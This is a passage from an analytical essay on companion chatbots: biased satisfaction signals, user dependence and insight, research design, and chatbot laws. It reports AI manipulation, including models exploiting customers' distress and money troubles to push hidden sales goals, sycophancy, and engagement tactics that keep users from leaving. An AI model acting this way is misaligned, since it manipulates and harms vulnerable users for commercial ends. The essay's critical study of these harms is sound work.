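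The other case is Meta's social characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a signal much like Chai's, which predicts whether the user will reply within ten minutes. The researchers decided that such signals were unsuitable for training the chatbot directly. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The researchers compared the resulting problem to ChatGPT's sycophancy. The share of positive signals also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the reply.

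Meta therefore took its main reward from trained annotators and used the signals only to help select training examples. Even so, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9% in a live test of one version, although a reward model preferred that version's replies to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. The team then limited how strongly the reward model could favour a new version. Such tests can catch a chatbot that scores well with its reward model but bores its users. They can't catch one that keeps users by making them feel guilty about leaving.

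The clearest recent evidence on targeting comes from chatbots that follow instructions. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden business goal, such as persuading an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Twelve used customers' distress or money troubles to push the goal. Among the nine models with downloadable weights, the rate of such exploitation was 6.7 percentage points higher when customers mentioned distress than when they said they felt calm, and 10.4 points higher when they mentioned money trouble than when they said money was no issue. GPT-6.1-sol, by contrast, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

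The study shows that many recent models can identify a weakness a person has disclosed and use it, which the small chatbot in the simulation had to learn. It does not replicate the simulation, because these models did not learn the goal from user feedback. Customers who said they had nobody to discuss the decision with were no more likely to be exploited than those who had family and friends, so loneliness may be a less obvious target than money trouble, at least for a sales assistant.

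Real companion chats provide only weak evidence that chatbots treat strongly attached users differently. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used transcripts to estimate what each chatbot seemed to prioritise in its replies. In an exploratory comparison, it found that Replika gave more advice to users who were strongly attached to it. Those users may have asked for more advice, and the finding does not show whether the advice was good for them.

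## Are the most affected users the least able to judge harm?

Training a chatbot on user feedback is most dangerous when the people it harms keep giving it positive feedback. They may do this because dependence impairs their judgement, in which case the most affected users would be the worst judges of what the product does to them. But people can also recognize the harm and keep using the app anyway.

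A harmed user may not notice the harm, may notice it but be unable to stop using the companion, may notice it but think the benefit is worth it, or may notice it only after leaving. The table shows what we would expect in each case.

| The user... | Ratings | Retention | Later regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| does not notice the harm | High | High | Little, unless something reveals the harm |
| notices but cannot stop | Mixed or falling | High, often with deletions and returns | Strong, and already present during use |
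| notices and thinks the benefit worth it | Fairly high, with specific complaints | High until something better comes along | Little |
| notices only after leaving | High until the end | High until an outside event ends the use | Appears after leaving |

While people are still using the app, four groups look much the same in satisfaction data: those who will never notice the harm, those who will notice it after leaving, those who consider the app worth the harm, and those it has not harmed. Only people who notice the harm and cannot stop are likely to stand out, because some of them give the app lower ratings but keep using it. To tell the other groups apart, researchers need evidence from outside the app or from a later date.

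### How the cases fit

The clearest cases of unnoticed harm are those of Claude users who adopted false beliefs and gave those conversations above-average ratings. Attachment may have had little to do with it, since anyone who holds a false belief is unaware that it is false.

Other harm is too small to notice, however good a user's judgement. In the year-long follow-up of Character.AI users, the drop in well-being linked to heavy use was too slight for anyone to feel.

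The teenagers who wrote on Reddit about lost sleep and neglected schoolwork, by contrast, noticed the harm but could not stop. The same is true of many people in Shen and colleagues' study of self-described chatbot addiction. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that willpower was often not enough for them, but that writing fan fiction or drawing worked well for those hooked on role-play. The role-players seem to have lacked a substitute more than insight. The 23% of participants in the British trial who came to like the chatbot less and miss it more may also belong in this group, if any of them had trouble stopping.

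The Replika user who had nightmares but blamed the programming rather than the character is harder to classify. Noticing harm is a separate step from holding the product responsible for it, and attachment may interfere with the second step even when it doesn't affect the first.

Evidence that people recognise harm only after leaving is scarce, mainly because most studies recruit current users. People who lose a companion against their will offer a partial test of whether separation reveals harm. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, includes a study of 25 Replika users in which updates and technical faults caused grief and led people to abandon the relationship. Replika's 2023 change also caused grief and anger. If separation reliably made people see that an app had harmed them, we would expect more relief. However, relieved users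 had little reason to post on a Replika forum, and a few weeks may be too short for people to reconsider.

These cases suggest that whether users notice harm depends at least as much on the kind of harm as on how attached they are. Strongly attached users can notice a lost night's sleep or a failed exam, while users with no attachment can fail to notice that they hold a false belief.

### Dependent but not lonely

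Some users appear to be both dependent and content. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 adults who used companion chatbots at least weekly, mostly Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. It used software to sort them into seven profiles by their habits, personality and social lives. The table shows four of the profiles, with scores in standard deviations from the sample average.

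| Profile | Share of users | Session length | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | +0.68 | −0.24 | +0.75 |
| Lonely moderate | 14% | −0.27 | +0.68 | +0.59 |
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | +0.19 | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| AI-wary light | 12% | −0.31 | −0.54 | −1.00 |

"Fulfilled dependent" users had the highest average score for problematic use, which covers signs such as loss of control and low mood when the chatbot is unavailable. Yet they were less lonely than average, had adequate social connections and said the chatbot had improved their dealings with other people. "Lonely moderate" users scored almost as high for problematic use but were nearly a standard deviation lonelier. A dependence score alone would not separate these two groups, and using session length to identify users at risk would pick out the less lonely group.

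The fulfilled users may have weighed the downsides and accepted them, or they may have missed some harm. They deserve to be believed about their loneliness, because no observer knows that feeling better than they do. Their claim that the chatbot improved their relationships is more open to doubt, since a partner or friend might disagree.

The profiles are rough, and Liu and colleagues call them exploratory. The silhouette score, a common check, is positive when people resemble their own group more than the nearest other group. Here it averaged −0.04, so the typical person fitted a neighbouring profile about as well as their own. The "dependent" label means only that these users scored high compared with others in the survey. The survey is good evidence that high problematic use and low loneliness can occur together, but not that 18% of companion users are dependent and happy.

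### What users say about their own dependence

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general chatbots at least once a week. When asked whether they felt dependent on chatbots, 74 agreed. But those 74 mostly disagreed with the statements on standard scales of problematic use, emotional dependence and AI addiction, and their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the lowest possible. If dependence stopped people from recognising it, we would expect something closer to the reverse, with people denying that they were dependent while their answers to detailed questions showed that they were.

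The participants seem to have meant something else by the word. They described turning to a chatbot first for almost any question, handing over schoolwork and decisions to it, and losing skills as a result. One programmer noticed their coding ability starting to atrophy after they moved from writing code to reviewing it. The scales draw heavily on addiction research and include little about fading skills, so users may have noticed a harm that the scales miss.

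Some respondents may also have meant that they depended on a chatbot much as a commuter depends on a car. They agreed that they were dependent but tended to disagree with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots". A person who has accepted the drawbacks of being dependent could consistently give both answers.

The study does not show that dependent people judge themselves well. The scales also rely on self-report, so Milton and colleagues compared two sets of answers from the same people, and neither set can independently verify the other. Anyone who was dependent without realising it would have been among the 216 who did not call themselves dependent. Only five of the 74 gave reasons connected with companionship, so the mismatch may be smaller on companion apps, where questions about emotional dependence are more relevant.

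A longer study suggests a way to identify people at risk without asking them to recognise harm. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up 114 adults from a five-week experiment in 2024. The original researchers had asked some of them to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day about topics such as stress and personal struggles. By the end, these participants reported more attachment and satisfaction, but no more dependence. The attachment may have been harmless, or five weeks may have been too short for anyone to notice a problem. A year later, their problematic use did not differ detectably from that of participants who had used AI as usual. This favours the harmless explanation, though a study of this size could miss a modest effect.

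People's motives were more informative. At the end of the experiment, some participants said they used AI to relieve loneliness or escape problems. A year later, they scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use than participants who had reported no such motive. Someone can truthfully say "I use it when I'm lonely" without judging whether the habit is good or bad, so asking about motives could help even if dependent users are poor judges of harm.

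However, Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only once, so some participants may already have had a problem when they stated their motives. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of the problematic use scale. Using AI to manage feelings seemed to explain more of the link than frequency of use did, but the scale includes turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety, so the two measures partly overlap. The scale's question about failed attempts to cut down is the most likely to identify people who notice a problem and cannot stop, but the team left it out because a separate questionnaire on dependence covered it.

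### When outsiders read the conversations

Self-reports cannot show what users fail to notice, so some researchers have studied the conversations themselves. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Replika and Character.AI conversations donated by 110 of the 303 adults whom Hwang and colleagues had surveyed. Five of the researchers read 114 chat histories, leaving out pure role-play. They looked for 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance and, separately, for 35 kinds of harm arising from the relationship with the chatbot.

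They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the histories and at least one harm in 10.5%, or 12 histories. The higher figure is less alarming than it sounds, because 62% of all the instances involved sharing one's private life or treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which are ordinary things to do on a companion app. One user met the definition by asking a character about its life as a spy. Stronger signs were rare. In five histories users indicated that they did not need to talk to other people, and in one the readers saw the user returning compulsively to the chatbot. Just five histories contained 61% of the messages that showed any sign of overreliance.

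Users had described most of the harms themselves. One woman told her chatbot that she felt sad to be venting to an AI because she seemed to have nobody else. Another user had not realised how lonely they were until they started talking to a companion. When a man disclosed his wife's affair and Replika responded by asking his name, he was furious and told it that it was not listening.

This limits what outside readers can add. They can see a user hand over a decision, such as whether to be upset with a boyfriend, and may judge that unwise even if the user doesn't. But they can't tell from a transcript whether the user has stopped calling a sister, unless the user mentions it. The 10.5% figure therefore leaves out most of the harm that users had failed to notice, if there was any. In another respect the figure may be too high, because Nguyen and colleagues counted dependency as a harm in its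 own right. Dependency made up 19 of the 117 instances, which guarantees some overlap between overreliance and harm.

*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes how a Carnegie Mellon University team hopes to find warning signs before serious harm occurs. The team expects unhealthy attachments to build up gradually, which would make them hard to spot early. It plans to study court documents from cases of alleged harm and to simulate conversations between chatbots and artificial users. Neither method can establish how well real users judge harm. The court documents should help trace how the worst cases developed, but they come from disputes in which one side blames the company. Simulated users can help test a chatbot, but they can detect only what researchers have designed them to detect.

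### The case for trusting users

Many users describe their dependence clearly. The teenagers on Reddit could list what they had given up, and the young adults in the American survey could describe which skills they were losing. The posts that Shen and colleagues studied show that a person can be dependent and know it. They cannot show what share of dependent users know it, because the researchers looked for people who already saw their use as a problem.

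There may also be fewer addicted users than people in the debate assume. Dolan describes how the critical review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues separated ordinary reliance from problematic use. By its standard, people who turn to a chatbot for reassurance do not have a disorder unless they lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite conflict and real harm. The 12 studies did not provide enough evidence to establish a distinct behavioural addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) had already questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* similarly distinguishes frequent use from dependence.

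The review is a good reason to stop calling every devoted user an addict, but it is weaker evidence that addiction is rare. Two of its 12 studies were preprints, and its search ended in 2025. The original search records had been lost, so the authors rechecked every source, removing two and adding one. The review also could not have found loss of control if the studies it covered did not measure it properly. In any case, people can misjudge harm without being addicted, as the Claude users with false beliefs show.

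Critics may also be reacting to the strangeness of these relationships. The science writer James Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, writes that the biologist Richard Dawkins "appears to have gone a bit mad" after befriending Claude and concluding that it was conscious. Dawkins could be wrong about Claude's consciousness and still be no worse off for the friendship. In the American survey of young adults, one participant thought an acquaintance who had asked a chatbot to plan their children's daily routine must be struggling. The same routine from a parenting book probably wouldn't have worried anyone.

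Some of this behaviour is so common that it is hard to treat as a symptom. In a 2026 survey of 7,027 people in four countries, described by Silicon Canals, at least a third reported some behaviour related to attachment, and about 21% named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets. However, the listed behaviours included being polite to the chatbot, which is weak evidence of attachment.

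The most serious objection to outside judgement is that it may be paternalistic. An observer might compare an evening with a chatbot to an evening with friends, which the user may not be able to have. In the donated conversations, one woman's chatbot urged her to see a therapist, and she replied that she couldn't afford one. She knew more about her options than the chatbot did or a researcher reading the transcript would. A lonely person also knows which friends would answer a call at night and how previous attempts to meet people went. If such a person says the app is the best option available, an outsider needs good evidence to disagree.

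The objection has limits, because using the app can change a person's options. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* argues that immediate, predictable affirmation may make people less willing to put effort into human relationships. If so, someone could be right every evening that the chatbot was the best company available and still have fewer friends after two years. This mechanism is plausible but not yet established, because the Character.AI surveys could not show whether heavy use reduced time with people or less time with people led to heavy use.

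The charge of paternalism also applies much more strongly to taking a companion away than to doubting a satisfaction signal. A company can decline to treat a thumbs-up as proof of benefit without overruling anyone. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, proposes a standard for when to worry about a user that does not depend on whether outsiders approve of the relationship. It accepts that a bond with an AI can support a person's life. The problem it identifies is repeated difficulty adapting when the relationship changes, with lasting distress or interference in daily life. Nobody has yet tested this standard, but it would give no reason to worry about many devoted users.

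### How far the comparison with addiction goes

Clinicians use the term impaired insight for patients with severe drug or alcohol problems who do not recognise how serious their condition is. Dependence on an AI companion might similarly damage the judgement a user needs to rate the companion.

The comparison fails in part because alcohol and other drugs act directly on the brain, unlike a chatbot. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, which involves no intoxication. Any loss of insight would then have to come from habit, learning or persuasion, which makes gambling a closer parallel than alcohol. Treuer and Incze also discuss rare cases in which chatbots may reinforce the false beliefs of vulnerable people. But poor insight is often part of psychosis itself, so those cases cannot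 show that attachment causes poor insight.

A doctor can check what a drinker says against a blood test. There is no such test for companionship, so a claim that a user "lacks insight" may mean only that the user and the observer disagree.

The comparison with drinking understates the problem in one respect, because a chatbot can tell users that their habit is fine. Some people in the Elon University survey had asked an AI to help them judge whether their use was healthy. If the chatbot tends to agree with its users, it may reassure people who have begun to have doubts.

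### The missing study

None of these studies combined users' ratings, a measure of dependence, an outside assessment and a later verdict for the same people. The Claude analysis had ratings and content but did not follow anyone over time. The Character.AI follow-up included people who had left but no outside assessment. The study of donated conversations came closest, because the donors had also answered a survey about their companions, but it did not include a later verdict.

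A better study would recruit people as they joined an app, before any bond had formed. It would collect the ratings they gave in the app and ask them every month how much good or harm it was doing them, from 0 (great harm) to 100 (great benefit). It would also ask about failed attempts to cut down and trouble functioning. Assessors who had not seen these answers would score the same months on the same scale, using chat histories, records of sleep and social contact, and an interview with a friend or relative. For each person and month, the researchers would calculate

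gap = user's score − assessors' score

A gap between a user's score and the assessors' score proves little by itself, because the assessors may disapprove of companion apps. A gap that widens as the user becomes more dependent is more informative. Suppose a user gives the app 80 in the second month and 80 again in the ninth, while the assessors' score falls from 75 to 45, so the gap grows from 5 points to 35. A year later, the researchers would ask the user to score the ninth month again. A score of 50 would suggest that the user had misjudged the app at the time, while a score of 80 would suggest that the assessors had missed something.

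Assessors might also disapprove more of heavier use, which would widen the gap even if users judged harm accurately. To check this, the researchers could give some assessors excerpts in which the companion appeared to be a human pen friend. If the same conversations worried those assessors much less, part of the gap would reflect stigma.

Later verdicts can be wrong too. Someone who left in anger may be too harsh, and someone who stayed may want to justify the time spent, so the study would need verdicts from both groups. Researchers could also ask randomly chosen volunteers to take a break of several weeks and then judge the app again. This would give the volunteers distance from the app without their having to decide to leave it, although anyone who relied on it in a crisis would need other support during the break.

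Such a study would have to be large. If one user in ten became dependent, 2,000 recruits would include about 200 dependent users. If 63% of them dropped out, as in the Character.AI follow-up, only about 74 would remain, and the dropouts might be the ones who had fared worst. The researchers would need to keep in touch with participants outside the app and pay them well to return. They would also need a company willing to share its ratings.

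## What ratings and retention from attached users can be used for

A company can stop misreading its satisfaction data without waiting for such a study. Each satisfaction signal records an event, such as a button tap, a return visit or a payment. Most of these signals also support a narrower conclusion that remains valid even when many users are attached.

### What each signal can still show

| Signal | Main distortion | What it can still show |
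|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | All three effects: people who left do not vote, heavy users vote most, and attached users may forgive a bad reply | Replies that users found broken or came to regret |
| Session length | Weighting: a few very long sessions raise the average | How much of people's time the app takes, and whether a change increased it |
| Retention | None of the three, because everyone who joined counts once, but the figure gives no reason for staying or leaving | When people leave, and whom to ask why |
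| Payments | Selection and weighting: few users pay, and some pay far more than others | What paying users will spend money on |
| Store reviews | Selection and judgement: people tend to write when they are grateful or angry | Specific complaints, and sudden changes in recent reviews |

Negative signals in ratings and retention are generally more trustworthy than positive ones. Users may give a thumbs-up out of habit, affection or relief, but a user who loves a character has little reason to vote down a reply unless something was wrong with it. In the Claude study, low ratings identified conversations that users regretted. At Chai, the reward model trained to avoid replies that users regenerated improved retention more than the one trained to prolong conversations. After an update changes a character's manner, however, attached users may mark down good replies because they miss the old ones.

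People may also keep using a chatbot because they have no better option. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Several had stopped therapy because of the cost, and one could not afford even an online service's reduced rate. Another avoided burdening friends with complaints but wished for a person to talk to instead of a bot. Participants worried about dependence and one-sided validation, but some kept using the chatbots anyway. Vecchione and colleagues call this a constrained choice.

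The chatbot may still be good for these users. They also described real support from it, and some would otherwise have had none. High retention is therefore decent evidence that an app is better than its users' alternatives, though those alternatives may be poor.

### The invented example, corrected

The invented example of an app that 1,000 people join gave three approval figures, depending on who was counted and how often. All three were calculated by taking the attached users' 90% approval at face value. Suppose these users would approve of only 60% of the replies if they reconsidered them some months later.

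| Way of counting | Attached users' share of the weight | Approval at face value | Approval after correction | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 69% | 80.7% | 60.0% | 20.7 |
| Every remaining user once | 31% | 69.2% | 60.0% | 9.2 |
| Everyone who joined, once | 8% | 47.6% | 45.2% | 2.4 |

The falls follow a simple rule:

error in the overall figure = attached users' share of the weight × error in their own ratings

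The attached users' ratings are 30 points too high in every row. That error raises the dashboard figure by 20.7 points but the figure for everyone who joined by only 2.4. Weighting by use therefore magnifies any mistake attached users make about the app, and weighting by time can magnify it further. If attached users spent three hours a day in the app and the others spent 15 minutes, attached users would account for 84% of the minutes, and the error would add 25 points.

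A company can rarely measure the judgement effect, but it can limit the damage by counting each person once instead of counting every rating. This takes almost no extra work. When training a reward model, the company can similarly cap the number of training examples from each person.

The figure for everyone who joined can hide serious harm to a few people. If all 80 remaining attached users came to disapprove of the app completely, the figure would fall only from 47.6% to 40.4%. A company that wants to know how attached users are doing has to look at them separately.

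### Asking people who left

The 47.6% figure relies on a guess about the 740 people who left, which could be replaced with survey data. The cheapest method is to email all of them. If 30% reply and 40% of those approve, the company still won't know what the other 70% think, so approval among everyone who joined could be as low as 27% or as high as 79%.

The company would do better to pick 100 former users at random and pay them enough that 80 answer. With the same 40% approval, the range narrows to 42% to 56%, plus about six points of sampling error at each end. Most companies could easily afford the payments, but people who closed their accounts may be impossible to reach.

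Contacting former users can also do harm. A message from the company may draw back someone who has deleted the app several times and is trying to stay away. An outside research firm could send the questions instead, with no link to the app. It should ask why people left, so that the company does not count someone who made friends and stopped needing a companion as a dissatisfied customer.

### Asking later

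A company can also ask current users to rate a conversation a week or a month later. In the British trial, the warm models lost most of their early lead in engagingness, which suggests that delayed ratings would change some decisions.

Measuring later makes every test slower, which is why Chai used conversation length as a stand-in for its 30-day measure. It also makes it harder to trace an outcome to one feature of the model, because after a month a user has read hundreds of replies and, as Denton and colleagues point out, people encounter AI alongside many other influences on their lives. Waiting doesn't correct every error either, since most of the Claude users who acted on false beliefs still held them when they described what had happened.

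A reasonable compromise is to collect delayed ratings from a few thousand people and check whether immediate ratings rank versions of the chatbot in the same order. If they do, the company can keep using immediate ratings to evaluate that kind of change.

### Well-being scales

The Character.AI surveys measured well-being with six short statements, so asking is cheap. The difficulty is that most effects are small and life is full of other events. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two randomly assigned groups, at the usual level of significance, a company needs about

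16 / d²

people in each group. A difference of 0.1 takes 1,600 people per group. A difference of 0.03, the size of the indirect effect in the Character.AI follow-up, takes nearly 18,000. Few academic studies could recruit that many, but an app with millions of users could do it in an afternoon.

It is also useful to ask users whether they would rather discuss a personal problem with a human or an AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports answers to this question from the OpenAI and MIT trial. Among participants assigned to personal conversations with ChatGPT, preference for a human fell by 10.3% over 28 days and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned to non-personal topics.

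The random assignment makes this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, despite the trial's high drop-out. People may simply have learned that the chatbot was better at such conversations than they expected, so the result is not evidence of harm. But a company would want to know that its product was changing whom people confide in, and thumbs-up ratings don't measure that.

Training a chatbot to raise well-being scores is riskier than measuring them. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because doing so earned hearts, and a chatbot rewarded for well-being survey scores might learn to cheer people up just before they answered. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes judging AI by how much it improves people's lives compared with what would have happened without it, set against its costs and risks. The framework does not let a gain in one area cancel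 a serious loss in another, a sensible rule for a product that might comfort people while harming their friendships. The paper also cautions that nobody has validated the framework and that it is not ready to serve as a reward function.

### Randomised breaks

Only a comparison with people who stop using an app can show how its users would fare without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This group spent more time with friends and family than the control group, and their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended. A later and much larger study of the weeks before the 2020 American election found gains of about 0.06 standard deviations from leaving Facebook and 0.04 from leaving Instagram.

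These gains are small, but the people who experienced them had been using the sites every day by choice, so their frequent use did not show that the sites were making them happier.

A break from a companion would be harder to interpret than a break from Facebook, because a companion exists only in its app, while Facebook users can still reach their friends by phone. Grief might lower users' well-being for the first few weeks even if they would be better off after six months, so researchers would have to keep measuring for months. The most attached users would also be the most likely to refuse to take part or to demand a large payment, which would bring back the selection effect.

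The company would have to pay participants and accept that some might never return. A gentler version would offer randomly chosen users a daily time limit or switch off their notifications. That would put fewer people at risk, but it would change their behaviour less, so the test would need many more participants.

### Keeping engagement out of the reward

Shi and colleagues want regulators to require companies to separate emotional support from engagement measures such as time spent and return visits. Meta partly did this by relying mainly on trained annotators for its social characters. Engagement with one version fell, which gives some idea of the commercial cost.

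Annotators' ratings also have a weakness: annotators have no bond with the character, so they may undervalue a running joke or shared memory that matters a great deal to the user. Companies can also train on written principles, but Denton and colleagues note that these methods still mostly assess single replies and miss effects that build up over months.

A company that keeps engagement data out of training can still select for engagement when it chooses which version to release. If it trains ten versions and ships the one with the best retention, the effect is the same as training on engagement, only slower. OpenAI's April 2025 update had passed an A/B test whose metrics included usage. Keeping engagement out of the reward therefore achieves little unless someone can also block a release that users return to more often.

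The case is weaker for another of their proposals, a cap on what a chatbot remembers from earlier emotional conversations. In the British trial, memory made no difference to participants' ratings. Forgetting can also hurt people who are already attached. Ruan and colleagues cite a New York Times report about a woman in love with ChatGPT who grieved each time her companion reached its memory limit and lost its memories of her, which happened about once a week.

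### Whether the market corrects the problem

There is some truth to the argument that none of these remedies needs outside pressure because a company that harms its customers will lose them. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days and restored GPT-4o soon after removing it. Replika partly reversed its 2023 change in seven weeks. In the goodbye experiments, the harsher tactics made people more inclined to quit. Computing costs also give companies a reason to limit heavy use by non-paying users.

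But in these cases users could see what the company had done and disliked it. Economists call something a "credence good" if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. Users can easily judge a companion's jokes, but its effect on their friendships over two years is closer to a credence good. They cannot cancel in response to a harm they do not notice, and the teaser that kept people talking longest did not significantly raise their intention to quit. The people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had noticed problems, but some stayed because they could not afford anything else. Even when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, some 20 million people still used it each month, and it failed mainly because it cost more to run than it earned.

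Lawsuits can address harm that doesn't lead users to cancel. According to the law firm ZwillGen, plaintiffs have alleged that chatbots fostered dependency or put engagement ahead of safety. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats after families sued, but their children had already died or harmed themselves. Courts also require an identifiable injury, and nobody will sue over a drop in well-being too small to notice.

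The law has also moved slowly. In September 2025, California's legislature passed a bill to keep children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, but the governor vetoed it, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). A year later he signed a different bill, named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported that bill, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The law's main requirements take effect in July 2027, about two years after Raine's death.

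The market seems good at correcting faults that annoy users. When users do not notice a harm or cannot escape it, correction has mostly come late and from other people. OpenAI's support for the law could fairly count as evidence that markets can work through reputation, but the company gave that support after a death and a public campaign, not because it had seen the problem in its usage figures.

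### Laws on companion chatbots

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Engagement-driven design | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Break reminders for minors | Not covered |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed, with main duties from July 2027 | Covered for minors | Limits on the use of children's personal information |
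| China's interim measures | In force | Covered for all users | Covered |

New York's law requires companies to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither duty affects how a company trains its chatbot or measures success.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, and companies must start filing annual reports in July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. This law too focuses on suicidal users. It also requires companies to remind minors to take breaks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). BillTrack50's *CA SB243* summarises the bill as banning unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive use, but the committee's account of the enacted law mentions no such ban. LegiScan's *Bill Text* limits the annual reports to a short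 list of items, so they will not show regulators how long people use an app. The law does let injured people sue.

SB 1119 goes much further for under-18s (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). By default, companies must limit minors to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications and long-term memory. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, flattering a child excessively, encouraging emotional reliance or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. A company that does not determine users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone.

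The law also restricts what companies may do with personal information from children's chats, which could affect what they train on. Independent auditors will check compliance. Their reports will be confidential, but the attorney general will publish a summary each year from 2028. The law will also make session length less informative about Californian minors, because the heaviest users will all stop at the same limit.

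China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, come closest to regulating the satisfaction signals themselves. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, but not to work assistants or customer service. They forbid companies to cater excessively to users in ways that induce dependence and damage users' relationships. A full Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that companies may not make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, the company must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This requirement would rule out most of the tactics in the goodbye experiments.

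Companies with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must file safety assessments that cover how long people use the service and how the company handles its training data. Officials who know what to look for could use these filings to detect a heavy reliance on engagement. A ban on making addiction a "goal" is harder to enforce, because a company that trains for retention can truthfully say it never aimed at addiction.

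The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's life or health has suffered. At its reported revenue of $100 million a year, Chai would take in that amount in under three hours. The power to shut a service down is a stronger threat, but Latham & Watkins think the rules are unlikely to reach providers outside China.

The draft rules would have required a company to get each user's consent before training on any of their conversations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The final version requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information. Many companion chats contain such information, so the rule still matters for privacy, but it may not make the training data more representative. If attached users are the most willing to share their chats, a reward model trained on consenting users' chats would give attached users even more weight than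 before.
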